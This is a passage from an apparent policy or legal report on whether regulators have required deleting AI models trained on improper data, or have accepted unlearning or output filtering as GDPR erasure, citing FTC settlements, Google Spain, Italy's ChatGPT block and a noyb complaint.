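The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has required a company to delete models without addressing what their weights store. Everalbum ran a photo app that promised to delete the pictures of users who deactivated their accounts, but it kept them. It also used users' photos to develop facial recognition. In a 2021 settlement, the FTC required Everalbum to delete the pictures, the numerical descriptions of faces it had derived from them, and any models or algorithms developed with users' facial data.

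The FTC reached similar settlements with WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, in 2022 over children's data, and with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid in 2023 over facial recognition in its shops. It was enough that each company had developed its models with data it should not have obtained or kept. The FTC did not have to show that anyone could recover a face or a child's details from the models.

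These orders come closest to the third meaning, because they try to put a company back where it would have been without the data. They also avoid the problem of verifying unlearning, because the company has to delete the whole model. The remedy suits a model built largely on improper data, but an authority seems very unlikely to order a company to destroy a general-purpose language model because one person's address appeared on one page of its training data.

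A company that has to delete source data may still be able to keep its model. In the 2025 settlement of *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a case brought by authors, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion and destroy the pirated book files it had downloaded, but the terms did not require it to destroy its models.

### Has any authority accepted unlearning or filtering as erasure?

European law sometimes allows search engines to make information harder to find without erasing it. In its 2014 *Google Spain* ruling, the Court of Justice held that people can have certain links removed from search results for their names even if the pages remain online. Regulators now treat such requests as exercises of Article 17. Under the EDPB's guidelines for search engines, removing a result doesn't normally require erasing the page from the search engine's index, since other searches may still lead to it. This compromise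 reflects the particular role of search engines, which help people find what others have published. It doesn't follow that a model's developer can treat data as erased when it is only hidden in the model's weights.

In 2023, Italy's data protection authority temporarily blocked ChatGPT. To lift the block, it required OpenAI, among other things, to let people have inaccurate data about them corrected, or erased if correction was technically impossible. OpenAI introduced a request procedure and the service returned. The authority came close to addressing whether suppressing an answer erases the data behind it, but did not rule that it does.

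Filtering can also block more than the person wants. In a 2024 complaint, the Austrian privacy group noyb described a public figure whose birth date ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could not block the date without blocking everything else about him.

The EDPB's opinion lists output filters and unlearning among the measures that can reduce harm to people whose data a developer uses. These measures can help the developer justify using the data, but that is different from fulfilling an erasure request. Unlearning could in principle also take a model outside the GDPR, which does not cover a model that passes both parts of the anonymity test, however the developer achieved this. No data protection authority is known to have decided that an unlearned model passes.
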